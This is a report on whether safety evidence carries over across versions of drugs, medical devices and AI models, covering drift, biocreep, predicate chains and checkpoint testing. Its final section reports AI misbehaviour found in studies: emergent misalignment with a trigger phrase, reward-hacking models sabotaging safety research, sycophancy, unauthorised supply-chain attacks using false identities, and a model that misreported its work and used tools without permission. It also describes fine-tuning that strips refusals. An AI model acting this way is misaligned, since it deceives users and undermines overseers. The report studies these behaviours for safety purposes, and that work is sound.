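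Someone also has to decide when a measurement is not enough and the whole case needs to be reassessed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends stating in advance what would trigger a reassessment, including model updates, jumps in capability and new information about threats. It also recommends setting limits on the case's validity, such as the model version and deployment it covers. Limiting the case to one version requires no assumption that versions are similar, but limiting it only by capability means assuming that models of similar ability also have similar propensities.

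Companies have been less precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" and calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

### The continuous-evolution pattern

Lee and colleagues offer a template for the argument a developer could make after each update, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its main claim is that system X "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four things support it:

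- The developer followed a formal procedure for the change.
- The new version shows "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks, compared with the previous version or an alternative system.
- Safety performance indicators, calculated over a rolling period, stay within limits set in advance.
- Records show that somebody checked and approved the updated safety case.

The comparison with the previous version explicitly relies on the two versions being similar, but failing to find a significant difference does not show that they are. Suppose a developer gives each version 100 dangerous prompts, and the old version fails on one and the new version on five. Statisticians would not normally call this difference significant, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time if the versions were equally safe. The new version therefore passes the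 comparison despite failing five times as often. With fewer prompts, it would be even easier to pass.

*Governed Capability Evolution* avoids the mistake of treating a statistically insignificant result as evidence of no difference. Its safety checks appeared to lower task success by about 5.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.094, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper treats this as a probable small loss.

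A better test is non-inferiority, which requires the developer to show that the new version is worse by no more than a stated margin. One hundred prompts would be too few to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. Lee and colleagues use this test in another of their patterns, for systems with no agreed right answers. The developer should also have to compare the new version with the previous one, because the option of using an "alternative system" would let it choose a weak comparator.

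The rolling indicators can also hide a change. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful incidents, and the developer monitors a 30-day average. After one day, 29 of the 30 days still come from the old version, so the average has risen by only about 3%. Lee and colleagues require evidence to carry timestamps and links to earlier versions, so a developer could separate the two versions' records. But the new version would then start with no record.

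## How small differences add up over many versions

A developer can properly compare every version with the one before it and still end up with a system much worse than the one a regulator first accepted. *Cumulative drift* is the total difference that builds up when developers compare each version only with its predecessor.

### Why "close enough" is not transitive

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, is an ancient version of this problem. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap. If you apply that rule often enough, you conclude that a single grain is a heap.

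A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "At least as safe as" is transitive, so a regulator could approve a long chain of versions on that basis without losing any safety. "No more than two points worse than" is not transitive, because if B scores two points below A and C scores two points below B, then C scores four points below A. After n comparisons that each allow a loss of m, the total loss can be as large as n × m.

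Safety limits are usually more definite than the number of grains that make a heap, but a developer can still cross one gradually. Suppose a pump's software detects 95% of blocked tubes, the regulator would never knowingly accept less than 80%, and each release detects two percentage points less than the one before. The eighth release detects only 79%, which is below the limit, even though the drop from the seventh was no larger than any earlier drop.

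The table shows this case and two others.

| Releases | Score, if each loses 2 points | Risk, if each adds 10% | Chance that every carry-over holds, at 95% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 1.1 times the original | 95% |
| 5 | 85% | 1.6 times | 77% |
| 10 | 75% | 2.6 times | 60% |

By the tenth release, the software misses 25% of blockages instead of 5%, even though it has passed every comparison. If risk instead rises by 10% with each release, it doubles by the eighth and reaches about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰) by the tenth.

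Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure, at each of ten releases, that the safety claim carries over from the previous one. If the steps hold or fail independently, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and it is highest when all ten steps depend on the same assumption. If a step fails, the tenth release may still be safe, but the chain of arguments no longer gives a reason to think so.

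A regulator could try to stop the drift by requiring each version to be at least as good as the last, but no finite test can establish this exactly. If the regulator demanded 95% confidence that the new version was no worse at all, a version exactly as good as the old one would fail about 95% of the time. Regulators therefore allow a margin in practice.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers call this kind of drift *biocreep*. Once doctors have a drug that saves lives, giving trial patients a placebo instead is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. If the new drug proves non-inferior, it may become the standard for the next trial.

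Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often this leads to the approval of an ineffective drug. They measured a drug's effect by its hazard ratio, here the rate of deaths or other bad events on placebo divided by the rate on the drug, and counted a drug as ineffective if its ratio was 1.10 or less. The first drug had a ratio of 1.5, and each new drug had to keep at least half the effect of the current standard, measured on a logarithmic scale. If each drug kept exactly half of its predecessor's effect, the ratios would be about 1.5, 1.22, 1.11 and 1.05, so the third replacement would be ineffective.

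That sequence is very unlikely if the trials work as intended. The researchers have to show that the drug is better than the margin, so a drug exactly at the margin should pass only about one time in 40, and three in a row would pass about once in 64,000 attempts. The ten releases of pump software drifted easily because each one only had to score within two points of the one before.

Each run of the simulation began with a placebo trial, followed by ten non-inferiority trials. Everson-Stewart and Emerson ran it 1,000 times for each of many combinations of drug quality and trial size. The table gives the worst result under each set of conditions.

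| Conditions | Runs that approved an ineffective drug | Runs that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| It falls, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the old drug | 48% | 36% |

In most combinations under the first set of conditions, no run ended with an ineffective drug being approved. Everson-Stewart and Emerson concluded that biocreep is rare unless the *constancy assumption* fails, meaning the old drug works less well in the new trial than in earlier ones.

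An example with invented figures shows why constancy matters. An old drug cured 60% of patients in its first trial, against 40% on placebo, so researchers allow a new drug to be up to 10 points worse than the old one, a margin of half the benefit. By the next trial, most patients who respond to such drugs are already taking one, so three-quarters of the volunteers cannot benefit. The old drug now cures only 45%. A useless new drug cures 40%, which is within the margin, so a large enough trial would pass it.

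Patients who don't follow their assigned treatment also make two drugs look alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Engineers could make a similar mistake by comparing two pump alarms in conditions that rarely set off either one.

The simulation also suggests that errors in the first assessment carry over to later ones, because overestimating the first drug's effect makes every later drug look better than it is. In one set of 1,000 runs, an ineffective drug was approved in 19. In those 19, the first trial had estimated the original drug's hazard ratio at about 1.9 on average, compared with 1.7 in the other runs and a true value of about 1.5.

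Another result is more worrying for successive versions of a system. In most of the simulations, the quality of new drugs did not depend on the current standard, so a bad drug could be followed by a good one. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also simulated new drugs that were, on average, slightly worse than the drug they were tested against. When the share of responsive patients also fell, 23% of runs approved an ineffective drug, compared with none when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed. Engineers usually build a new version from the last one, so it inherits any unnoticed loss.

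### Versions also improve

One objection is that drift need not be harmful, because new versions are often better. The simulations partly support this. The standard treatment tended to alternate between getting better and getting worse, and when new drugs varied widely in quality, the approved ones improved over time.

Real trials also give some support. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, found that new treatments were slightly better on average than the old ones in 63 registered trials. They concluded that a general decline was not imminent, but still saw a serious risk of approving individual treatments that were worse. Komorowski, Bai and colleagues, in *Secondary Analysis of a Systematic Review*, also found little sign of erosion in 32 trials of antifungal drugs, though they warned that their sample was small.

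Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, were less reassuring. They took the margins from 174 trials and simulated how often a treatment that passed would really be worse than the old one. For the median trial, this happened 56% of the time, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse. If half are worse, then on average about 36% of those that pass would be worse. The positive average in Beryl and Vach's trials suggests that the 56% may be too high.

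Even if improvements and losses balance on average, they may not balance for a particular product. Suppose each release of the pump software is equally likely to gain or lose two points. The expected score after ten releases is still 95% (ignoring the ceiling at 100%), but there is about a 17% chance that it has fallen by at least eight points. A regulator has to decide about this particular pump, because improvements in another company's pump don't help this one's patients.

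Products also tend to improve in the ways that people check. Customers notice and reward a pump that is quieter or easier to program, but they are much less likely to notice that its alarm now fails once in 5,000 times instead of once in 10,000. The objection is therefore strongest for qualities that developers measure at every release and weakest for rare failures.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

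The FDA's 510(k) procedure compares a new medical device with one already on the market, called its predicate, and has produced some very long chains of devices. The best-known example is the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its predicates in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, using the FDA's database and documents from its Freedom of Information office. They found 95 different devices going back more than five decades, including 52 socket components.

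The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, an Australian joint replacement registry reported that surgeons were having to replace an unusually large number of the implants. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales estimated that about 13% of them needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

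The length of the chain was only part of the problem. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) explains that the ASR XL combined three characteristics and that DePuy compared each with a different predicate. Each characteristic resembled something already in use, but nobody had tested the combination in patients, and it shed metal particles.

This case shows that a chain of comparisons can end in a dangerous device, but not how often that happens, because Ardaugh and colleagues chose an implant that had already failed. A good implant might have just as many predicates.

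Lefkovich and Rothenberg use the term "predicate creep" for change that builds up through repeated clearances. They looked for it in the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, by checking the FDA's product codes, which group devices by purpose and technology. The 50 devices in that ancestry had 15 different codes, including those for an operating table, a retractor and a gauze sponge. Codes are quicker to check than technical details, but a different code shows only that the type of device has changed, not that the newer device is unsafe.

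### Surgical meshes and recalled predicates

In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the ancestry of all 77 surgical meshes, sheets used to support weak tissue, that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, rather than choosing a known failure. A typical mesh cited one predicate, the earlier device it was claimed to be equivalent to, which was about four and a half years old. The median mesh had 33 ancestors, over about seven generations on average. If a reviewer were 95% sure that the claim of equivalence held at each of seven generations, the chance that all seven held would be about 70%.

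Zargar and Carr could trace 52 of the meshes back to the first generation of predicates, products that were on the market before 1976. Every trail that went back this far ended at one of six meshes. The other trails stopped at a device whose public records listed no predicate. Zargar and Carr could find no clinical data in the FDA's public summaries for any of the eleven meshes that each had more than 100 descendants.

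Three of the ancestors were recalled for design or material flaws. They made up less than 1% of the predicates in the network, but 12 of the 74 new meshes with known predicates (16%) descended from at least one of them. This does not by itself show that those 12 are dangerous, because a mesh can share a recalled ancestor's material without sharing the flaw, or cite it for an unrelated feature. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports that 10.8% of surgical mesh and similar tissue products were recalled, more than double the rate for lasers and energy devices, but that does not show whether the meshes with recalled ancestors are the riskier ones.

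Studies that compare recall rates provide more direct evidence. We have seen that devices cleared on predicates with the most serious kind of recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves. That figure comes from *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, which began with 156 devices that had such a recall between 2017 and 2021. The study identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of these (44%) had used a predicate with the same kind of recall.

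The estimate of 6.4 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 11.4. It also doesn't prove that faults pass from one device to the next. Some types of device are riskier than others, and some companies may be more careless, or more willing to announce a recall. Matching can remove only some of these differences.

According to MedTech Dive, Everhart and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled themselves. Devices that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled. One plausible reason is that faults in an older device have had more time to emerge. If so, favoring recent predicates, as the 510(k) procedure does, keeps each change small but leaves less time to find out whether the previous device was safe.

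### Predicate chains for AI devices

Medical devices that use AI have even younger predicates. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the predicates for devices authorised in 2024 had a median age of 2.2 years. The three recalled meshes were each on sale for three to five years before being recalled. If faults in AI devices took that long to emerge, many of the devices would have become predicates for newer ones before anyone noticed. But Almarie and colleagues looked only at each device's immediate predicate, so their study can't show how long the chains are. More than a third of the predicates did not use AI.

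A device's purpose can drift as well as its technology. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the ancestry of 98 AI devices that help doctors read medical images. The 67 that sort scans by urgency and the six that only detect abnormalities all kept the function of their original predicate. But the 25 that help with diagnosis descended from two devices, one for breast lesions and one for broken bones. Transpara, a breast cancer device, cited the bone device as its predicate and then became the most cited predicate in that family, mostly by other breast cancer devices. A program that looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound cited one that looks for breast lesions.

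How often one program finds fractures in images is no evidence of how often another finds tumours, even if the programs have a lot in common and testing them may raise the same questions. Clearing a device based on a predicate with a different purpose is safe only if the manufacturer tested the new device thoroughly for its new purpose, in which case the predicate contributed little to the safety argument. Youssef and colleagues compared the devices' stated purposes, not their accuracy, so their study does not show that any of them works badly.

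Other studies have found similar changes of purpose. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* examined 24 intensive care devices cleared through 510(k) and named three whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and kinds of image. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), covering clearances from 2019 to 2021, found that devices' tasks often changed along the chains of predicates in radiology, but that only a few recalls might have involved the AI. Few recalls are weak evidence of safety when the devices are new and a missed diagnosis is hard to trace to the software.

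### When the reviewers' standards drift

The standard can also change while the system stays the same. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA came to accept a fault that eventually destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of seven in January 1986.

Engineers knew from the late 1970s of problems with the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. They investigated each problem, made a repair such as adding heat-resistant putty, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, their judgement seemed to be confirmed because the shuttle kept coming back. They then assessed the next problem against what they had accepted last time, not the original design. Vaughan told Astronomy magazine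 that this went on until "accepting the failure was normal and routine for them".

Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. It is hard to tell apart from learning because staff followed the prescribed procedures. Engineers should sometimes relax a limit when experience shows that it was too strict, and a run of safe flights is some evidence of that, but here the evidence was weak. The shuttle had completed 24 missions before Challenger's last, and by the 3/t rule, 24 successes show with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster per flight is below about one in eight. The damaged O-rings were also evidence that the joint was not working as designed.

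The main change was in what NASA would tolerate, so comparing the latest shuttle with the first would not have revealed this kind of drift. A regulator reviewing pumps could make the same mistake even if the pumps did not change. Suppose the limit for an alarm's delay is two seconds, and a reviewer passes a pump whose alarm takes 2.2 seconds because the difference seems trivial. If the next reviewer treats 2.2 seconds as the standard and is just as lenient, a delay of 2.4 seconds will pass too.

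One account of one disaster can't show how common this is. But Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, at the same agency, which suggests that even a famous disaster may not be enough to stop it.

### Comparing every version with a fixed anchor

The simplest remedy is to compare each new version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. If the pump software may never score more than two points below the original's 95%, every later release must score at least 93%. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, similarly recommends margins that depend at least partly on the original placebo trials. The EU's Code of Practice also limits which AI models can serve as a reference.

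A fixed anchor is easy to use for software if the developer has kept the old version and can run it again. It is harder to use for discontinued machines, and for drugs, where a new placebo trial may be unethical. Researchers can't rely on the old results alone, because the patients or the conditions may have changed. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this problem for treatment duration by testing all the durations in the same trial.

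An anchor does not reveal any hazard that the original lacked, such as radio interference from a new sensor. It also preserves mistakes in the first assessment, like the overrated drugs in the simulation, and it doesn't protect later improvements. If the fifth release scores 99%, the sixth can fall to 93% and still pass, so the developer also needs to compare each release with the best version so far.

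### Setting a total allowance for change

A regulator could instead limit the total change over a series of releases. If the limit were a 10% increase in risk over ten releases, each release could add only about 0.96% on average. Developers could divide the allowance as they liked, perhaps using half of it for one valuable feature.

Changes this small are very hard to measure, and the errors can add up too. Suppose each comparison has a standard error of one point, and the developer tests both versions afresh each time. The sum of ten comparisons has a standard error of √10, or about 3.2 points. Comparing the tenth release directly with the original would have a standard error of only one point. An allowance therefore works best when the developer also compares new releases with the original.

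The FDA's predetermined change control plans list permitted changes to a device but don't necessarily limit their combined effect. Few manufacturers use these plans yet. Almarie and colleagues found them in the summaries of only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024.

An allowance covers only what the developer measures, and it relies on small changes having small effects. A change may use up little of the allowance when tested alone but be dangerous when combined with an earlier one. An allowance also does not cover changes in the users or surroundings, which can make an old system less safe even without a new release.

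### Reassessing from scratch

A regulator could assess the system from scratch every few versions. If it did this for every fifth release, no release would be more than four comparisons away from a full assessment. If each comparison allowed a 10% increase in risk, the risk could grow to at most 1.46 times the assessed level, instead of 2.6 times after ten releases without a full assessment. The regulator could leave room for this increase by requiring the fully assessed version to be well inside the limit.

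This is the only one of the four remedies that involves looking directly for new hazards, and it also takes the longest. As a rough guide to the delay, in 2024 the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear an AI device by comparison with a predicate, and 372 days for one on the De Novo route, which is for new types of device without a predicate. The De Novo devices were probably harder to assess anyway, so the lack of a predicate probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

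A full reassessment may also be less thorough than it sounds. Rita Redberg, who worked on the study of the hip implant, told UCSF (2013) that even premarket approval doesn't always involve a randomised trial, and she wanted one for high-risk devices. No trial is large enough to detect very rare failures, so for those the regulator has to rely again on the record of earlier versions.

Drift can still do harm between assessments. Reviewers who have gradually come to tolerate more risk will also apply their looser standard to a full reassessment. To prevent this, the regulator can write down the pass mark before seeing the results, keep every earlier pass mark on file, and require new evidence for any change to it. Reviewers from outside the organisation may be quicker to notice when something has become normal that shouldn't have.

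### Withdrawing bad precedents

If one version proves dangerous, the regulator can stop new safety arguments from relying on it and re-examine the systems whose arguments already do. For medical devices, disqualifying any predicate that has had a serious recall would be a fairly easy way to prevent the most obvious mistakes, though some manufacturers would lose a predicate whose fault had nothing to do with their own device.

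Tracing the existing descendants takes more work. The FDA's summaries list only a device's immediate predicates, so Zargar and Carr had to reconstruct the rest by hand. In 128 cases they could not identify a mesh's predicates. A public database of predicates would make tracing much easier. Some descendants would turn out to be safe, and patients might lose access to them while manufacturers looked for other evidence.

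Stricter rules could also discourage useful new devices. In Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), Karaca-Mandic, a researcher on the study of recalls and older predicates, defends the 510(k) procedure as a source of innovation and competition and recommends more guidance on specific predicate characteristics.

Withdrawal usually comes late. By the time of Zargar and Carr's study, the three recalled meshes had 24, 13 and 10 descendants. A waiting period before a new device could serve as a predicate would give faults more time to appear, but companies would then have to compare their products with older technology, which would differ more. Withdrawal also misses gradual drift. In the pump example, the first seven releases are each acceptable and the eighth falls below the limit, so there is no bad precedent to withdraw.

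## Whether test results hold for later checkpoints and successor models

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports tests of refusals, jailbreaks and written reasoning on the version released on 5 December. Tests of dangerous capabilities and red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI said the later changes improved how well the model followed instructions and formats. It called them "incremental post-training improvements", noted that the base model (the pre-trained network underneath) was the same, and "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

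OpenAI added this explanation two weeks after it published the card. The blogger thezvi had complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the company was not testing the same o1 it released. By the time it added the explanation, OpenAI had also launched another update, on 17 December, which it said the card did not cover.

OpenAI's explanation is an argument from similarity. In the scheme for safety claims, the source and target match because they share a base model, and OpenAI addresses their differences with the word "incremental". It gave no measurements to support that word, though it could have run a sample of the dangerous-capability tests on both checkpoints and published the scores.

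OpenAI used the same argument for o3-mini, a smaller model it released soon afterwards, but relied on it less. It carried over the results of red teaming and of two persuasion tests involving people, and ran every other test on the final version. Tests that need people are expensive to repeat, so there is good reason to want to reuse them, but the expense isn't evidence that their results would stay the same.

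### Capabilities at two checkpoints

The inference that earlier test results still hold is most plausible for capabilities, because a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training. For example, training o1 to format tables properly would not teach it virology.

But many tests of dangerous capabilities run the model as an agent, which must send commands to a computer in an exact format. Suppose a near-final checkpoint can work out how to do 60 of 100 hacking tasks but sends a badly formed command in 20 of those 60, so it passes only 40. If the developer fixes the formatting before release, the released model passes 60, although its knowledge of hacking hasn't changed. Better instruction following, the change that OpenAI described as incremental, could raise a score in this way.

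The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has compared two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In AISI's first report, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. The later checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

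The gap between 3 and 6 successes is weak evidence by itself, because two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence. A conclusion from the first checkpoint that Mythos Preview could not complete either simulation reliably might still have been true of the second, but a conclusion that it could not complete Cooling Tower at all would have been false. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can "meaningfully change" its estimates of what frontier AI can do.

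A change in score between checkpoints matters more when the old score was close to the level that would change the decision. When OpenAI released o1, its rules allowed it to deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. A checkpoint far below that limit could improve considerably without crossing it, so an old result would still support the decision even if the exact score was out of date. A checkpoint just below the limit might cross it after nothing more than a formatting fix.

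Developers now more often test the final version, so they don't have to rely on results from earlier checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says its evaluations used the final snapshots unless otherwise specified.

### Refusals after fine-tuning

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its development, and further training can undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on ten examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, which cost them less than 20 cents. The model gave harmful answers to 1.8% of 330 harmful instructions before the fine-tuning and 88.8% afterwards.

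That experiment was an attack, and no developer would make such a change by accident. Qi and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to ordinary updates. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions and answers that would have given a reviewer no cause for concern. The rate of harmful answers rose from about 5% to over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2.

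The models in these experiments are old, and developers have since learned to mix safety examples into later training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the measured size of such effects varies with the benchmark and the automated judge. But the experiments still clearly show that a small, well-meant change can affect refusals. For this reason, OpenAI was right to run o1's refusal tests on the release version, even though it reused the capability results.

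Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges. Retraining the model does not change a classifier, so results about which texts it blocks should carry over if users send the same texts. But the standard a classifier must meet can still change. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards of Claude Fable 5 for Fable 5.1 because it judged that the new model was still below the next threshold for biological risk. For hacking, it chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests.

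### Emergent misalignment

Propensities can change while capabilities stay the same. The o1 system card gives an example from a test that asks about people of different social groups. Some questions have a clear answer, while others give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown". On the clear questions, the earlier o1-preview scored 94% and o1 scored 93%. On the others, o1-preview scored 63% and o1 scored 96%, a difference an evaluator would have missed by comparing the two models only on the clear questions.

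The newer model was better in that case, but in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a change for the worse. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with code that had security flaws, without telling the user. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. For instance, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice.

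The 20% figure overstates how far the change spread, because Betley and colleagues had picked questions that showed it well. On a longer list of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. But a rise from roughly zero to 6% would still be intolerable in a product with millions of users.

In a control experiment, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become misaligned. Since the code was the same, the misalignment must have come from what the original examples implied about the assistant, namely that it was deceiving its users.

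The fine-tuned model also still refused many harmful requests, unlike a model trained to obey them. A developer that repeated its refusal tests after this fine-tuning could have missed most of the damage. In another experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers to other questions about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. The model would have looked as safe as the original to a tester who did not know the phrase.

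Later work found the same effect in other models and with other data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. When Betley and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases, with higher rates in more capable models.

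A small amount of data can also reverse the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reported that about 120 good examples were enough to bring a misaligned model's rate of misaligned responses back to zero on their test. This is encouraging for developers, but it is also further evidence against judging an update by its size.

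One can object that all these researchers chose bad data on purpose, whereas a developer screens its data. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic answered part of this objection in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The tasks came from Anthropic's real training and were chosen because a model could cheat on them. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It tried to sabotage a safety research project 12% of the time when asked to work on the project's code.

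Anthropic's researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. It then behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks, so results from one kind of use did not carry over to another, even for a single checkpoint. The experiment was partly artificial because the researchers had supplied the documents about cheating. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. The outcome therefore depended on a detail of the prompts that a summary of the update might well leave out.

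This evidence shows that a harmless-looking difference between two checkpoints, such as "more practice at coding", can change how the model behaves in conversations about something else. An analyst doing a change impact analysis would have no link to follow from the coding practice to that behavior. The evidence doesn't show how often a normal update causes such damage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

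OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of an ordinary update that passed its tests but behaved badly after release. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

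Before release, the standard tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's tests for approving releases did not include one for sycophancy, and the company decided to go ahead based on the scores and the trial.

The user trial was misleading, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose users preferred the new version in 55% of comparisons with the old one, where 50% would mean no preference. The extra five points could come from better answers or from more praise, and the trial doesn't show which. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence of a problem. Under the last premise of the scheme for safety claims, which concerns whether there is better evidence against the conclusion, that unease should have delayed the release until somebody found out what the testers were noticing.

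Repeating every earlier test on the new version would not have helped, since none of them measured sycophancy. Asking which behaviours the new reward might encourage could have helped, because sycophancy is a fairly obvious risk of rewarding a model for pleasing users.

### Successor models

If a few weeks of further training can change a model this much, test results should be less likely to hold for a successor, which may be larger and trained on new data. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, allow an unusually full comparison because evaluators have tested both on capabilities, propensities and safeguards.

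AISI tested capabilities on a simulated company network it built, called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security experts had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to compromise the network in any attempt, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault.

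AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions would not behave this way. The network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies, but they do little to weaken the comparison between the models.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found large gains. In its FrontierCyber tests, models try to break into real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether they can carry out a whole attack.

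| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | Never succeeded | Succeeded in all 11 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The older model's results would have predicted the newer model's very badly on Zero Energy, poorly on most of Irregular's tests, and perfectly on the elite tests. Before anyone had tested GPT-6 Astra, there was no obvious way to tell which tests they would predict well.

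In another set of simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model invented false identities and inserted malicious code into mock open-source projects, without touching a real system.

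OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer conversations and tasks. The company also reruns old jailbreaks on the new model as regression tests. These tests can show that known attacks no longer work, but a more capable model may be vulnerable to attacks that would have made no sense on its predecessor.

So between one model and the next, the capability for harm rose, a dangerous propensity became more common, and the safeguards got stronger. A general statement that the two models were similar, or that one was safer, would have hidden all three changes. A safety case needs separate arguments about capability, propensity and safeguards. Good results on jailbreak tests can't make up for a missing propensity test, because a model that attacks without being asked can do harm without being jailbroken.

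OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled the release. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the new model was better at completing difficult tasks without help but had regressed in two areas: it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the decision.

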